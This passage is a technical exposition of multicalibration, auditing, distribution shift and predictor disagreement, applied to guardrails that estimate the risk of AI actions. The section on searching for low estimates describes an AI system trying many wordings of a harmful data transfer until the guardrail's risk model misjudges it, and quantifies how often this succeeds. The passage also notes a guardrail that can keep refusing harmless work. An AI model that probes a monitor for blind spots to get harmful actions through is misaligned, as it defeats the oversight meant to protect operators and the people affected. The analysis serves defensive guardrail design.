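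### Learning can be easier than checking

Theorists often model such a learning method as an oracle for empirical risk minimization (ERM), which takes weighted, labelled cases and returns the rule in the class that fits them best. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, October 2026) gives an algorithm that reaches multicalibration with about d/ε³ cases and a moderate number of calls to the oracle, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that rules in the class can split into two groups in every possible way. Earlier algorithms of this kind needed 1/ε⁷ cases or more.

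An algorithm that can list the groups needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² cases. With ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, that is about 100 million cases, compared with 10 billion using the oracle. Okoroafor proves that algorithms using the oracle can't avoid the higher requirement, apart from logarithmic factors, if d is at least about 1/ε and they make only polynomially many calls. The proof places a few revealing groups among exponentially many random decoys, and some decoy always fits the query at least as well as the revealing groups do. The lower bound therefore applies to algorithms that access the class only through the oracle, and it doesn't show that any class with a known description is hard.

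Estimating the multicalibration error of a given predictor can be harder still. For a known group, we can see at each predicted value whether the predictions are too high or too low, and add up the sizes of the errors. To find the worst group, the oracle must be given the direction of error to look for at each value. With m predicted values, there are 2^m possible patterns of directions, and the right one depends on the group we haven't found yet. Okoroafor shows that a method for this problem could also solve the classic hard problem of splitting the nodes of a network into two sets with as many links as possible between them. Each node becomes a predicted value, and each pattern of directions becomes a split. Even estimating the error to within a small constant factor is therefore infeasible in general, unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. This holds even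 for some classes of groups where the oracle runs very fast.

Learning is easier than auditing because the learner chooses the predictions. With m predicted values, fewer than 4m fixed patterns of signs are enough to determine the error to within a factor of √m. A learner can reduce the error on each pattern below ε/√m, which guarantees a total error below ε. An auditor cannot change the predictor, so if there are 100 predicted values and the measured error on these patterns is 0.01, the true error could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1, even without sampling noise.

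### What an outside auditor can still do

These results make it hard to certify a predictor but not to refute one, because an auditor needs only one failing group and can confirm it on fresh labels by estimating a single average. Naming the groups in advance also avoids the hard search. By a standard bound, about 270,000 labelled cases are enough to estimate the weighted errors for 1,000 groups in 20 ranges of predictions, all to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If an open-ended search finds no failing group, the auditor has still learned little about groups the search could have missed.

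An auditor could also ask for a predictor that uses few values. With ten values there are only 1,024 sign patterns, so checking them all is easy. Evenly spaced values would be too coarse for a guardrail with a refusal threshold of 0.001, so most of the ten would have to lie near or below the threshold.

Another option is to require swap multicalibration, which allows a different group at each predicted value. The auditor can then search at each value separately, with 2m calls to the oracle. A low swap error guarantees a low ordinary error, but not the reverse. Okoroafor gives a calibrated predictor that, with 100 values, has an ordinary error of 0.0025 and a swap error of 0.25. Builders would also need more data, because the known algorithm that uses only an oracle needs about d/ε⁴ cases to reach the swap standard. An auditor may sometimes find it more practical to inspect how the builder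 trained and corrected the predictor, since the guarantee comes from that procedure.

### Checking with incomplete labels

All these figures assume that every case has a correct label, which an outside auditor may not be able to get. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show that weaker information can be enough. Suppose the auditor has a sample of cases known to be yes and a separate sample of cases with no labels. If π is the overall share of yes outcomes, then for any auditor function c,

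E[ c · (y − p(x)) ] = π · E[ c | y = 1 ] − E[ c · p(x) ].

This works because c·y is zero whenever the outcome is no. The auditor estimates the first average from the known yes cases and the second from the unlabelled cases. For a finite class of tests, the uncertainty shrinks at the same rate as with full labels.

Incident reports and activity logs fit this description well. In the earlier example, a guardrail screened a million actions, and all 198 harms came from 1,000 recognisable actions with a predicted risk of 0.0002. Suppose an auditor has 50 reports of harm, all from that group, and knows that the overall rate of harm is 0.000198. The auditor can then calculate the group's weighted error as 0.000198 − 0.0000002 = 0.0001978, without labelling any other action.

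However, the auditor has to know π, and an estimate of π that is twice the true value would roughly double the calculated error here. The reported cases must also be a random sample of all harms. If people mostly report obvious harms, the formula won't capture errors on subtle ones.

Futami and Ishida give a similar formula for two unlabelled collections with different, known shares of yes outcomes. The formula divides by the difference between the shares, so a difference of 0.1 increases the sampling noise about tenfold, and the auditor needs about 100 times as many cases. In their experiments on real data, estimates from weak labels could track those from full labels. Models trained on weak labels were often less well calibrated, but corrections based on weak labels sometimes improved even models trained on full labels.

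### Several properties of one outcome

A user may need more than one number about an outcome, such as the expected financial loss from an action and how much the loss could vary. A model that predicts only the variance cannot, in general, be multicalibrated. In the earlier example, one action always has outcome 0 and the other always has outcome 1. Calibration on each action requires a predicted variance of zero, but calibration on the pair then requires 0.25. Predicting the mean as well solves the problem, because the two actions no longer share a prediction.

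In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) study lists of k properties in which each makes sense once the earlier ones are fixed. They prove that, for k of at least 2 and under regularity conditions, about 1/ε^(k+2) cases are necessary and sufficient. Each property has about 1/ε possible values, so there are about 1/ε^k combinations of predictions, and each combination needs about 1/ε² cases.

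At a tolerance of ε = 0.01, a mean and an average deviation from it need about 100 million cases, while mean, variance and skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) need 10 billion. A risk manager might want to know the loss that an action exceeds only 1% of the time, and the average loss when it does. This pair also needs 1/ε⁴ cases. A yes/no question about whether the loss will exceed a fixed limit needs only 1/ε³ cases, or 1 million at the same tolerance, but doesn't show how far the loss might exceed that limit.

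## When the questions change or the predictions affect the outcome

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the labelled sample and all later questions come from the same fixed population of cases. In practice, the questions change. A hospital's patients get older, new kinds of software appear, and people who know about a guardrail choose actions that get past it. Predictions can also change outcomes, as when a warning leads someone to prevent the predicted harm.

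### A new mix of familiar cases

The mildest change is a different mix of the same kinds of question. Take the predictor that gives all 1,000 questions a 20% chance, when half have a true chance of 35% and half 5%. If nine tenths of next year's questions are of the 35% kind, 32% of all that year's questions will turn out yes, and the predictions will be 12 points too low on average. The predictor was perfectly calibrated on the old mix, but that alone doesn't guarantee it will be calibrated on a new one.

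Let w(x) be the number of times more common a case x is in the new population than in the old. In the example, w is 1.8 for the riskier half and 0.2 for the other half. An average over the new population is then a weighted average over the old one:

E_new[ y − p(x) ] = E[ w(x) · (y − p(x)) ].

If W is the largest weight, w(x)/W lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as an auditor function. If the class C contains it, multiaccuracy with tolerance γ implies

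| E_new[ y − p(x) ] | ≤ γ · W.

With γ = 0.001 and weights w of up to 50, the average error in the new population is at most 0.05. The bound γ/m for a group with a share m of all cases is the same bound with w set to 1/m inside the group and 0 outside.

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) introduced this use of multicalibration, though its theorem needs only the weaker property that we have called multiaccuracy. The usual alternative is propensity scoring. An analyst collects unlabelled cases from the new population, estimates how much more or less common each kind of case is there, and reweights the old labelled data to match. The analyst has to repeat this for every new population, whereas a multiaccurate predictor is trained once, before anyone knows where it will be used. Kim and colleagues prove that the predictor's error is at most that of the best propensity scoring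 in a chosen family, plus the tolerance and a term for how poorly that family describes the change in population.

All of this assumes that the relationship between x and y, and so p*(x), is the same in both populations. A population of older patients is no problem if the records include age. But if a software supplier is compromised, updates with the same description become more dangerous, and reweighting last year's updates won't reveal the change. The weights must also be finite. A kind of action that never occurred in the old population has no labelled cases to reweight, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

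The table shows what each standard still guarantees when only the mix of cases changes.

| Standard | Guarantee in the new population |
|---|---|
| Calibration or decision calibration | None in general |
| Multiaccuracy | A correct average, if the class contains the weights |
| Multicalibration | Calibration, if the class contains the weights multiplied by functions of the prediction |
| Outcome indistinguishability (OI) | As for multiaccuracy or multicalibration, depending on whether the tests see the prediction |
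| Omniprediction | Near-optimal decisions, if the builder also included weighted versions of the tests |
| Low training loss | A correct average for the best network of almost any size, if a small network can compute the weights |
| Cautious Bayesian bound | A bound on every action, if the true theory covers the new cases and the guardrail keeps it |

For every standard between the first and last rows, the permitted error grows by a factor of up to W.

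### Evidence from health and voting surveys

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two American health surveys linked to death records. They trained a random forest on 20,050 adults from one survey and used it to estimate 15-year mortality in the other. The first survey had sampled old people more heavily, so 27.7% of its participants died, compared with 17.6% in the second. The table gives the size of each method's error in percentage points.

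| Method | Everyone | Aged 18–24 | Aged 75 and over | Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Propensity scoring, one model for everyone | 2.4 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Propensity scoring, one model per group | – | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Random forest | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Random forest after correction | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The correction reduced the forest's error overall and in 11 of 12 demographic groups, without using data from the second survey. A forest trained on reweighted data did slightly better overall, with an error of 0.35 points, but reweighting requires knowing the target population. But only 2.2% of young adults died, so an error of 1.8 points made the estimate for them almost 80% too high. A guardrail deals with even rarer outcomes, for which a small absolute error matters even more.

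In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used online interviews to estimate how many people had voted in the 2014 midterm election, and artificially exaggerated the differences between the interviewees and the target population. A predictor corrected with linear functions had low error overall. One corrected with decision trees did well when a tree described those differences, but had considerable error when a logistic model did.

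Ye and Li found the opposite in simulations with more irregular changes, where linear corrections helped little and trees helped much more. They suggest trees as a safer default when little is known about the coming change. The voting experiment shows that this default can fail, so including both kinds of function seems wiser if there is enough data.

Ye and Li also extend the theory to classes that contain only an approximation of w. For yes/no outcomes, the additional error is at most the average gap between the approximation and the true weights. If the class misses 3% of the new cases but matches the mix of the rest, the additional error is at most 0.03. They also show that if the class contains the products of the weights and the groups, the predictor remains multicalibrated on those groups in the new population, though with a looser tolerance. A builder who expects the mix to change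 and needs to check groups afterwards therefore has to include these products in the class.

### When someone searches for low estimates

None of these papers discusses people who choose actions because a guardrail rates them as safe, but the same reasoning applies. Actions chosen this way form a new population, in which the predictor underestimates risk more often.

Suppose every action has a 1% risk of harm, and a predictor assigns 0.5% to half of them and 1.5% to the other half. Its average estimate is right. But someone who drafts ten actions at random and submits the one with the lowest estimate will almost always submit one rated 0.5%, so harm will be twice as frequent as predicted. Multiaccuracy doesn't prevent this, because this selection weights actions by their predictions.

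Exact calibration does prevent it if people draw their drafts from the usual population and select them by estimate alone, because the actions with an estimate of v still cause harm at a rate of v. Calibration within a tolerance γ gives weaker protection. Choosing the draft with the lowest estimate out of N makes any case at most N times more common, so with γ = 0.001 and 100 drafts, the average error could reach 0.1.

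Protecting against someone who searches among versions of one dangerous action for one with a low risk estimate is harder. Suppose bulk data transfers make up 1% of all actions and 10% of them cause harm. The world model usually estimates this risk correctly, but it gives an estimate of 0.01% for one wording in 1,000. In ordinary use, these misjudged transfers are one in 100,000 actions, so their error weighted by frequency is only 0.000001. Suppose also that, out of a million actions, half a million others have the same 0.01% estimate and cause about 50 harms. The ten misjudged transfers add only about one more, so the predictor looks calibrated at that value.

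If the model's errors on different wordings are independent, an AI system that tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding a misjudged one. If the guardrail blocks all the others, every transfer that gets through has 1,000 times its estimated risk. Misjudged transfers are 100,000 times as common among the transfers that get through as among ordinary actions. The bound γ·W therefore guarantees an average error below 0.05 only if γ is below 0.0000005 and the class includes a function that picks out the misjudged wordings.

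Errors of this kind can exist at every predicted value. In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) arrange cases in a grid. With 100 rows and 100 columns, the predictor gives every case in row k a chance of k%, and exactly the first k cases in the row turn out yes, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. For each row, one of the listed groups contains only the cases in that row that turn out yes, and all of them. But a row is only 1% of the population, so no group's weighted error exceeds 0.0025. If yes means harm, someone can repeatedly submit the one case in the first row that is certain to cause harm, and the predictor will put the risk at 1% every time.

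Their stricter standard, strict multicalibration, resembles swap multicalibration in allowing a different group at each predicted value. For yes/no outcomes, a predictor that is multicalibrated with a small enough tolerance ε² can meet the stricter standard with a tolerance of 4ε after suitable rounding. Under this result, a strict tolerance of 0.04 requires an ordinary tolerance of 0.0001. Strict multicalibration still averages errors across predicted values, weighting each value by how often it is predicted in the original population, so it can permit a large error at a low value that is rarely predicted.

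An operator can label a sample of the actions people submit and correct the predictor on those. This is probably the best response when the harms are minor. But changing the predictor changes which actions a search will find, so the operator has to keep sampling.

### Predictions that change outcomes

School districts in the United States use early warning systems to find students who are unlikely to graduate. If the district helps such a student and she graduates, the prediction looks wrong, even though it was useful. Kim and Perdomo (2022) study such predictions in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. They replace p*(x) with p*(x, a), the chance of a yes for case x after decision a.

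When predictions affect the outcome, accuracy and good outcomes can conflict. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of graduating without help and a 90% chance with a tutor. If the school cared only about the accuracy of its forecasts, its best choice would be to expel her, because it could then forecast a 0% chance of graduating and be certain of being right.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that it is always possible to predict accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For instance, if teachers give up on students with low forecasts, a forecast of 20% might lead to a 20% graduation rate, and a forecast of 80% for the same students might lead to an 80% rate. Both forecasts are calibrated, so we can't choose between them just by comparing predictions with outcomes.

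Kim and Perdomo propose predicting the outcome of every available decision and letting users choose. A performative omnipredictor is a function p(x, a) from which each user can work out a decision rule that does nearly as well on her own loss as any rule in a benchmark class. The users' losses can conflict, with one user wanting a yes and another a no. If a circuit of size s can compute each loss and each benchmark rule, there is a performative omnipredictor whose size is polynomial in s and the number of decisions, divided by ε². As with ordinary OI, the size doesn't depend on how complicated reality is.

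The theory covers how a decision affects one person's outcome, but not how it affects which people appear or what features they have. Kim and Perdomo can allow for outside changes in the mix of cases by using weights, as before. But they exclude cases where people change their own features in response to the predictor, such as when someone rewords an action until a guardrail accepts it.

### Blocked actions have no outcomes

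A guardrail can only allow or block an action, and it needs p*(x, allow), the chance of harm if it allows the action. When it blocks an action, nobody learns what that action would have done.

Recording blocked actions as harmless because no harm followed would be a serious mistake. In the earlier example, 1,000 actions that changed permissions on a shared database had a true risk of 0.198. If a guardrail blocks them all and the log shows "no harm" for each, a model retrained on the log will predict that such actions are safe. A guardrail that uses this model will allow the next 1,000, which will cause about 198 harms.

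Leaving blocked actions out of the training data avoids this mistake, but then the guardrail learns only from the actions it allows. Harms from those actions can reveal that it underestimated a risk, but if it overestimates a risk and blocks the action, no outcome reveals the error, and it may go on refusing harmless work indefinitely. The operator can still compare predicted and actual harms from allowed actions, but she can't check whether a higher threshold would serve her better.

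Kim and Perdomo's learning algorithm needs data from decisions assigned at random, so a guardrail must allow some actions that it would otherwise block. If the operator allows a random 5% of the 1,000 database actions, she can give each observed outcome a weight of 20 to represent all 1,000. She will then learn that the risk is about 20%, but about ten of the allowed actions will cause serious harm. To be 95% confident that the risk of a blocked action is below 0.001, she needs about 3,000 allowed actions without a single harm.

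Allowing fewer actions reduces the harm but makes the weights larger and the estimate noisier. *Doubly robust estimators for generalizing treatment effects on survival outcomes* describes the same problem in medical trials, where weighting can be highly unstable if some kinds of patient have almost no chance of taking part. If they have no chance at all, weighting is impossible because the trial has no data on them. An operator can instead run blocked actions in an isolated copy of the system or ask experts to judge them, but then she has to assume that the copy's results or the experts' judgments match what would really happen.

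### Guarantees for any sequence

Another approach does not assume that cases are drawn from a population. In each round, the predictor receives a case, outputs a probability and then receives the outcome. The sequence can follow any pattern, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the prediction method. To guard against such an opponent, the predictor makes some of its choices at random.

For a group function g(x, p) with values between 0 and 1, the multicalibration error after T rounds is

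Σᵥ | Σ g(xᵢ, pᵢ) · (pᵢ − yᵢ) |,

where the inner sum covers the rounds i with prediction v. Known methods keep this total below the order of T^(2/3) · √(log N) for all N groups at once, ignoring smaller factors. Dividing by T gives an average error of about 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. The exponent comes from the same trade-off between rounding and noise that determines how much data multicalibration needs for a fixed population.

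*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) proves that no method can improve on the exponent 2/3. For ordinary calibration, a slightly smaller exponent is possible because a forecaster can deliberately misstate some probabilities so that her errors cancel. The proof uses three groups to prevent this. In each round, the forecaster can read the true chance from the case, and this chance moves through evenly spaced values between 25% and 75%. The first group contains the predictions clearly above the true chance, the second contains those clearly below it, and the third contains those close to it. If she often misstates the chance, error accumulates in one of the first two groups. If she reports it honestly, she has to use many different values, and random noise at each of them accumulates in the third group.

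These three groups don't even overlap. They are difficult because they depend on the prediction, so a forecaster doesn't know which group a round belongs to until she has made her forecast. If there are a fixed number of groups that depend only on the case, she can run a separate calibrated forecaster for each combination of groups and achieve the better exponent. This no longer works when the number of groups grows with T, and the paper proves essentially the same lower bound for a collection of such groups that grows only as (log T)³.

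Farina and Perdomo's method (February 2026) guarantees an online form of OI for generative models, in which the total gap a test can detect grows at most in proportion to √T. Random variation would produce a gap of about this size even if the real outcomes had come from the model itself.

One example is a physical system with a hidden state, observed through noisy measurements. If the tests are linear in the last ten measurements, with coefficients of total size at most 1, the average gap is below 0.01 after 400,000 steps, even if an opponent chooses the noise. The method doesn't recover the system's governing equations, so the model may give no insight into how the system would respond to an untried intervention.

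For a guardrail, these methods have the great advantage of covering changing questions and deliberate searches. But they need the outcome of every round that counts towards the error, and the outcome of a blocked action is never observed. The builder can get around this by choosing groups that exclude blocked actions, so that those rounds don't count. A predictor can then satisfy the guarantee by blocking everything, so the operator needs a separate limit on refusals.

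### Why averages don't prevent a single disaster

Online guarantees limit the total error, which may still grow with time. Suppose the test counts harms and every action is allowed. On the same scale as Farina and Perdomo's example of predicting the next word, their bound on the gap between actual and predicted harms after T actions is 4√T. After a million actions, there could be up to 4,000 more harms than predicted, an average of 0.004 per action. After 100 actions, there could be up to 40 more, or 0.4 per action.

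The bound is never below 4, so at every point in the sequence it allows one harm to which the predictor assigned probability zero. A method that learns from its errors can recover from a bad rainfall forecast, but later accuracy can't make up for an error that destroys the system or kills people. The average gives a disaster in the first week the same weight as any other single error.

Better algorithms can't remove this problem, because a single event provides little evidence about a probability. If a predictor gives an action a risk of one in 10,000 and the action causes a disaster, the estimate may still have been right. The cautious Bayesian bound covers each action separately, but only if the true theory is among the candidates.

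Even with a correct risk estimate for every action, a guardrail can allow so many actions that their combined risk is too high. Keeping the average risk per action below one in 100 million is enough to keep the chance of an irreversible disaster below 1% over a million actions. Confirming a risk that low from outcomes alone would take about 300 million actions without a disaster. An operator can instead test predictions of more frequent events that often precede a disaster, such as an unauthorised change that someone notices and reverses. The statistical guarantees would then apply to those events, and the operator would need some other reason to believe that a predictor that predicts them well also predicts disasters well.

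## When two predictors pass the same tests and disagree

Suppose a guardrail can use either of two predictors, A and B, and both have passed every test that the builder ran. For one proposed action, A predicts a 1% chance of harm and B predicts 30%. With a refusal threshold of 5%, the guardrail would allow the action if it used A and block it if it used B.

None of the standards settles this case. Most of them limit only errors averaged over many cases. Suppose B's estimate is higher than A's throughout some set of actions, and both predictors are multiaccurate on that set with tolerance γ. Then

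(share of actions in the set) · (average gap between A and B) ≤ 2γ.

With γ = 0.001 and a gap of 0.29, the set can contain up to 0.7% of all actions, or 7,000 in a million. This limit holds only if the class of groups includes the set. Outcome indistinguishability allows more extreme disagreements. When an encryption key determines the outcomes, a predictor that contains the key and one that always predicts 50% can both pass. The cautious Bayesian bound applies to single actions, but bounds of 1% and 30% are both valid if the true chance is 1% or less.

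### The probability of a single event

We can't settle which predictor is right about the action by counting how often it causes harm, because it will happen at most once. The groups it belongs to can also have different frequencies of harm. Suppose A relies on the text of the command and B on the history of the account that sent it, and that commands like this one cause harm 1% of the time, while actions from accounts like this one cause harm 30% of the time. Both figures can be correct, but we can't infer from either one how often such a command from such an account causes harm.

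Doctors face the same problem. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, points out that valid methods can give the same patient very different risks. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid sees little reason to expect the frequency of the outcome to approach a fixed value as we narrow the group to people more like the patient.

He therefore treats a risk as relative to the information used. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 40% chance to some cases, a second well-calibrated forecaster with additional information will give those cases various probabilities, but over all such cases they will average 40% in the long run. Two good predictors with different information can therefore disagree about nearly every case without either having made a mistake. It's then better to combine their information than to choose between them.

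Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of some prediction method, even the probabilities we give to the faces of a fair die. On his account, we can use calibrated predictions to work out how many of a set of events will happen, but not which ones. That is enough to foresee the total result of many decisions with equal stakes, but it helps much less with a single action that might do irreversible harm.

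### Turning a disagreement into a test

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein accept in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that nobody can know individual probabilities, but they argue that two people who agree on the data can't keep disagreeing about many of them. The cases on which two predictors differ form a group, and comparing their predictions with the frequency of yes outcomes in that group will show that at least one predictor is wrong.

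Suppose A says 0.1 and B says 0.4 on the same 10% of cases, they agree everywhere else, and 25% of the disputed cases turn out yes. Each predictor has a squared error of 0.21 on the disputed cases, so comparing their scores gives no reason to prefer either. But both are off by 0.15. Raising A's predictions to 0.25 lowers its squared error over all cases by

0.1 × 0.15² = 0.00225,

and lowering B's predictions to 0.25 gains the same amount. About 100 labelled cases from the group, or 1,000 from the whole population, are usually enough to show that the frequency is neither 10% nor 40%. A frequency of 25%, halfway between the two predictions, is the least favourable one for this method. If the frequency were 10%, A would need no correction, and correcting B would gain 0.009.

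In general, A's prediction may be higher than B's in some cases and lower in others. The Reconcile algorithm works on the cases where the predictions differ by more than ε, and continues as long as these make up at least a fraction α of all cases.

1. Separate the cases where A is higher from those where B is higher. At least one of these sets holds a share α/2 or more.
2. On that set, the two average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is more than ε/2 away from the observed frequency.
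3. Among both sets and both predictors, find the largest value of share × error². Shift that predictor on that set by its average error, and return to step 1.

Each shift lowers one predictor's squared error by at least (α/2) · (ε/2)² = αε²/8, or half as much once the algorithm rounds its corrections. The number of shifts is therefore at most 16/(αε²) times the sum of the two predictors' initial squared errors. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/(α³ε²) labelled cases. With α and ε both 0.1, that is 100,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 1,000 to estimate the frequency in a single group of that size with the same precision. The number of cases needed doesn't depend on how complex the predictors are, but the cases have to be new to both of them.

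Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein stress that their method guarantees that the two predictors will agree, not that they will be correct. If A and B make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

They also show that people can keep challenging a predictor with new groups after its release, without fresh labels each time. If the predictor's owner reuses the data carefully, one labelled dataset is enough for a number of challenges that grows exponentially with the dataset's size.

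### Results on real models

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran Reconcile 4,517 times on pairs of simple models with similar accuracy, using five datasets on subjects such as income, credit and crime. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. Nearly all runs ended with no disagreement. However, the researchers treated only gaps of more than 20 percentage points as disagreement, so predictions of 1% and 20% would have counted as agreement.

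Behzad and colleagues also merged collections of models by reconciling them one after another. The order affected the result. On one dataset, the squared error was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. On the dataset where they compared this method with plain averaging, averaging did better. But reconciling was robust to bad models. It gave better predictions than a majority vote until they had replaced every model with random guesses, whereas two or three such replacements could ruin the vote's predictions.

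Large disagreements may also be a sign that more training would help. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) gives bounds on the average squared difference between two models trained on separate samples. For four common methods, this difference shrinks towards zero as, for example, the number of boosting rounds or the size of the network grows. The analysis compares the two models with their average. If L is expected squared error, then

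L(average of A and B) = ½ · L(A) + ½ · L(B) − ¼ · E[ (A − B)² ].

If A and B differ a lot, averaging them must therefore lower the error a lot. In the earlier example, E[ (A − B)² ] is 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009, and a quarter of that is again 0.00225. The average of two networks with n nodes is a network with about 2n nodes. So if doubling the size would hardly lower the loss, the best networks of size n must nearly agree.

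This argument resembles the one Błasiok and colleagues used to derive multicalibration from low loss, and it is just as weak for rare cases. If one predictor gives 1% and the other 30% for one action in 100,000, that disagreement adds less than 0.000001 to their average squared difference.

### Close predictions, different actions

Predictors that agree to within one percentage point can still lead to different decisions. A guardrail with a refusal threshold of 0.001 will allow an action if one predictor's estimate is 0.0001 and block it if the other's is 0.01.

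*Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) shows that reconciling two predictors can also make decisions worse. In one of its examples, with numbers added here, a hospital treats patients whose predicted chance of illness is above 50%. Half of the patients are certain to be healthy and the other half are certain to be ill.

| Predictor | Prediction for healthy patients | Prediction for ill patients | Squared error | Wrong decisions |
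|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 0.40 | Half |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0.36 | All |
| A after Reconcile | 60% | 40% | 0.36 | All |

A's predictions average 30%, but half of the patients are ill, so Reconcile raises every prediction by 20 points. This lowers A's squared error and makes A identical to B. However, it also makes A wrong about the healthy patients, the only ones it had been right about, so A is now wrong about everyone.

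Decision calibration alone doesn't produce agreement either, as a variant of another of their examples shows.

| Share of cases | True chance | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 26% | 26% |
| 10% | 90% | 26% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 26% |
| 40% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Both predictors are perfectly calibrated, so they are also decision calibrated for every loss, and they have equal squared error. Yet they give a user with a 50% threshold opposite recommendations in a fifth of cases.

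Du and colleagues propose an algorithm, ReDCal, that applies decision calibration to the disputed cases.

1. Among the users' decision problems, find the pair of actions over which the predictors disagree most often. Ignore cases where both predictors give the two actions nearly the same expected loss.
2. On the disputed cases, choose the predictor that is further off about the difference in loss between the two actions, and shift its predictions there by their average error.
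3. Decision-calibrate that predictor on the same cases, so that the shift doesn't lead users to a worse action.
4. Repeat until every set of disputed cases is smaller than a chosen share.

Squared error falls with each round, and the builder can make the possible increase in any user's loss as small as she likes. In the hospital example, the predictors recommend different actions only for the healthy patients. B's prediction for them is less accurate, so ReDCal lowers it from 60% to 0%. Both predictors then recommend treating nobody, which halves B's wrong decisions. But every ill patient is still missed, because both predictors already recommended against treating them.

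In tests on ImageNet photographs and skin lesion images, ReDCal lowered users' losses on new images more than Reconcile did, and Reconcile sometimes raised them. Reconcile was better at lowering squared error. Running ReDCal after ordinary decision calibration reduced losses further. The tests used loss functions that were wholly or partly random, so the size of the benefit for a real hospital is uncertain.

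The method needs much more data when thresholds are low. If the loss from a harm is 1 and the loss from a refusal is 0.001, ReDCal must account for differences in loss below 0.001. The sample size that Du and colleagues prove sufficient to keep the disputed cases below 1% of all actions is then more than a trillion, ignoring constants.

### Disagreements too small to test

Some disagreements will remain about sets too small, or harms too rare, for anyone to test. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein imagine a man, Kasey, among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They cannot determine his true probability. But since there are few people like him, a decision-maker can feasibly consult experts about each one, or use whichever prediction is more favourable to that person. When the predictor is a guardrail, the people who might be harmed have the stronger claim to the benefit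 of the doubt.

Predictor A gave the earlier action a 1% chance of harm, and predictor B gave it 30%. The guardrail could take the higher estimate and block the action. A threshold of 5% means that a harm is as bad as 20 refusals, so blocking is worse than allowing by 0.8 of a refusal if A is right and better by five refusals if B is right. Blocking is therefore the better choice if B has more than about a 14% chance of being right.

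However, this rule blocks more harmless actions with every predictor added. If each of ten predictors independently gives a high estimate to 1% of harmless actions, the guardrail blocks almost 10% of them. The rule can also underestimate the probability of harm, because every trained predictor's estimate may be too low. Taking the highest estimate from a set of theories rules this out only if the set includes the true theory.

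The guardrail could instead abstain and pass the action to a person for review. If the predictors disagree about one action in 1,000, a million actions lead to 1,000 reviews, which take 250 hours at 15 minutes each. The delay may also do harm. A reviewer who sees only the record the predictors saw is in effect a third predictor, so she is more useful if she can find out something new, such as who asked for the action and why.

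The operator could also gather data by trying similar actions. Nine trials without harm would rule out a risk of 30% with 95% confidence. But if B is right, the nine trials have a 96% chance of causing at least one harm. The problem remains for lower risks, because ruling them out takes more trials. Such trials make sense only in an isolated copy of the system, or for harms the operator can tolerate. She also has to decide which actions count as similar, which is the reference class problem again.

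Past disagreements are a safer source of data. The operator can find them without labels by running both predictors on old records, and then label only the disputed actions. Suppose she finds 50 past actions of various kinds to which A gave about a 1% probability of harm and B about 30%. If B is usually right in such disputes, about 15 of the actions caused harm, and if A is, probably none or one did. The labels show which predictor has been more reliable when the two disagree in this way, though they don't give the new action a probability of its own. The comparison covers only actions that the guardrail allowed, and it may mislead her if the new action is unlike all of them.
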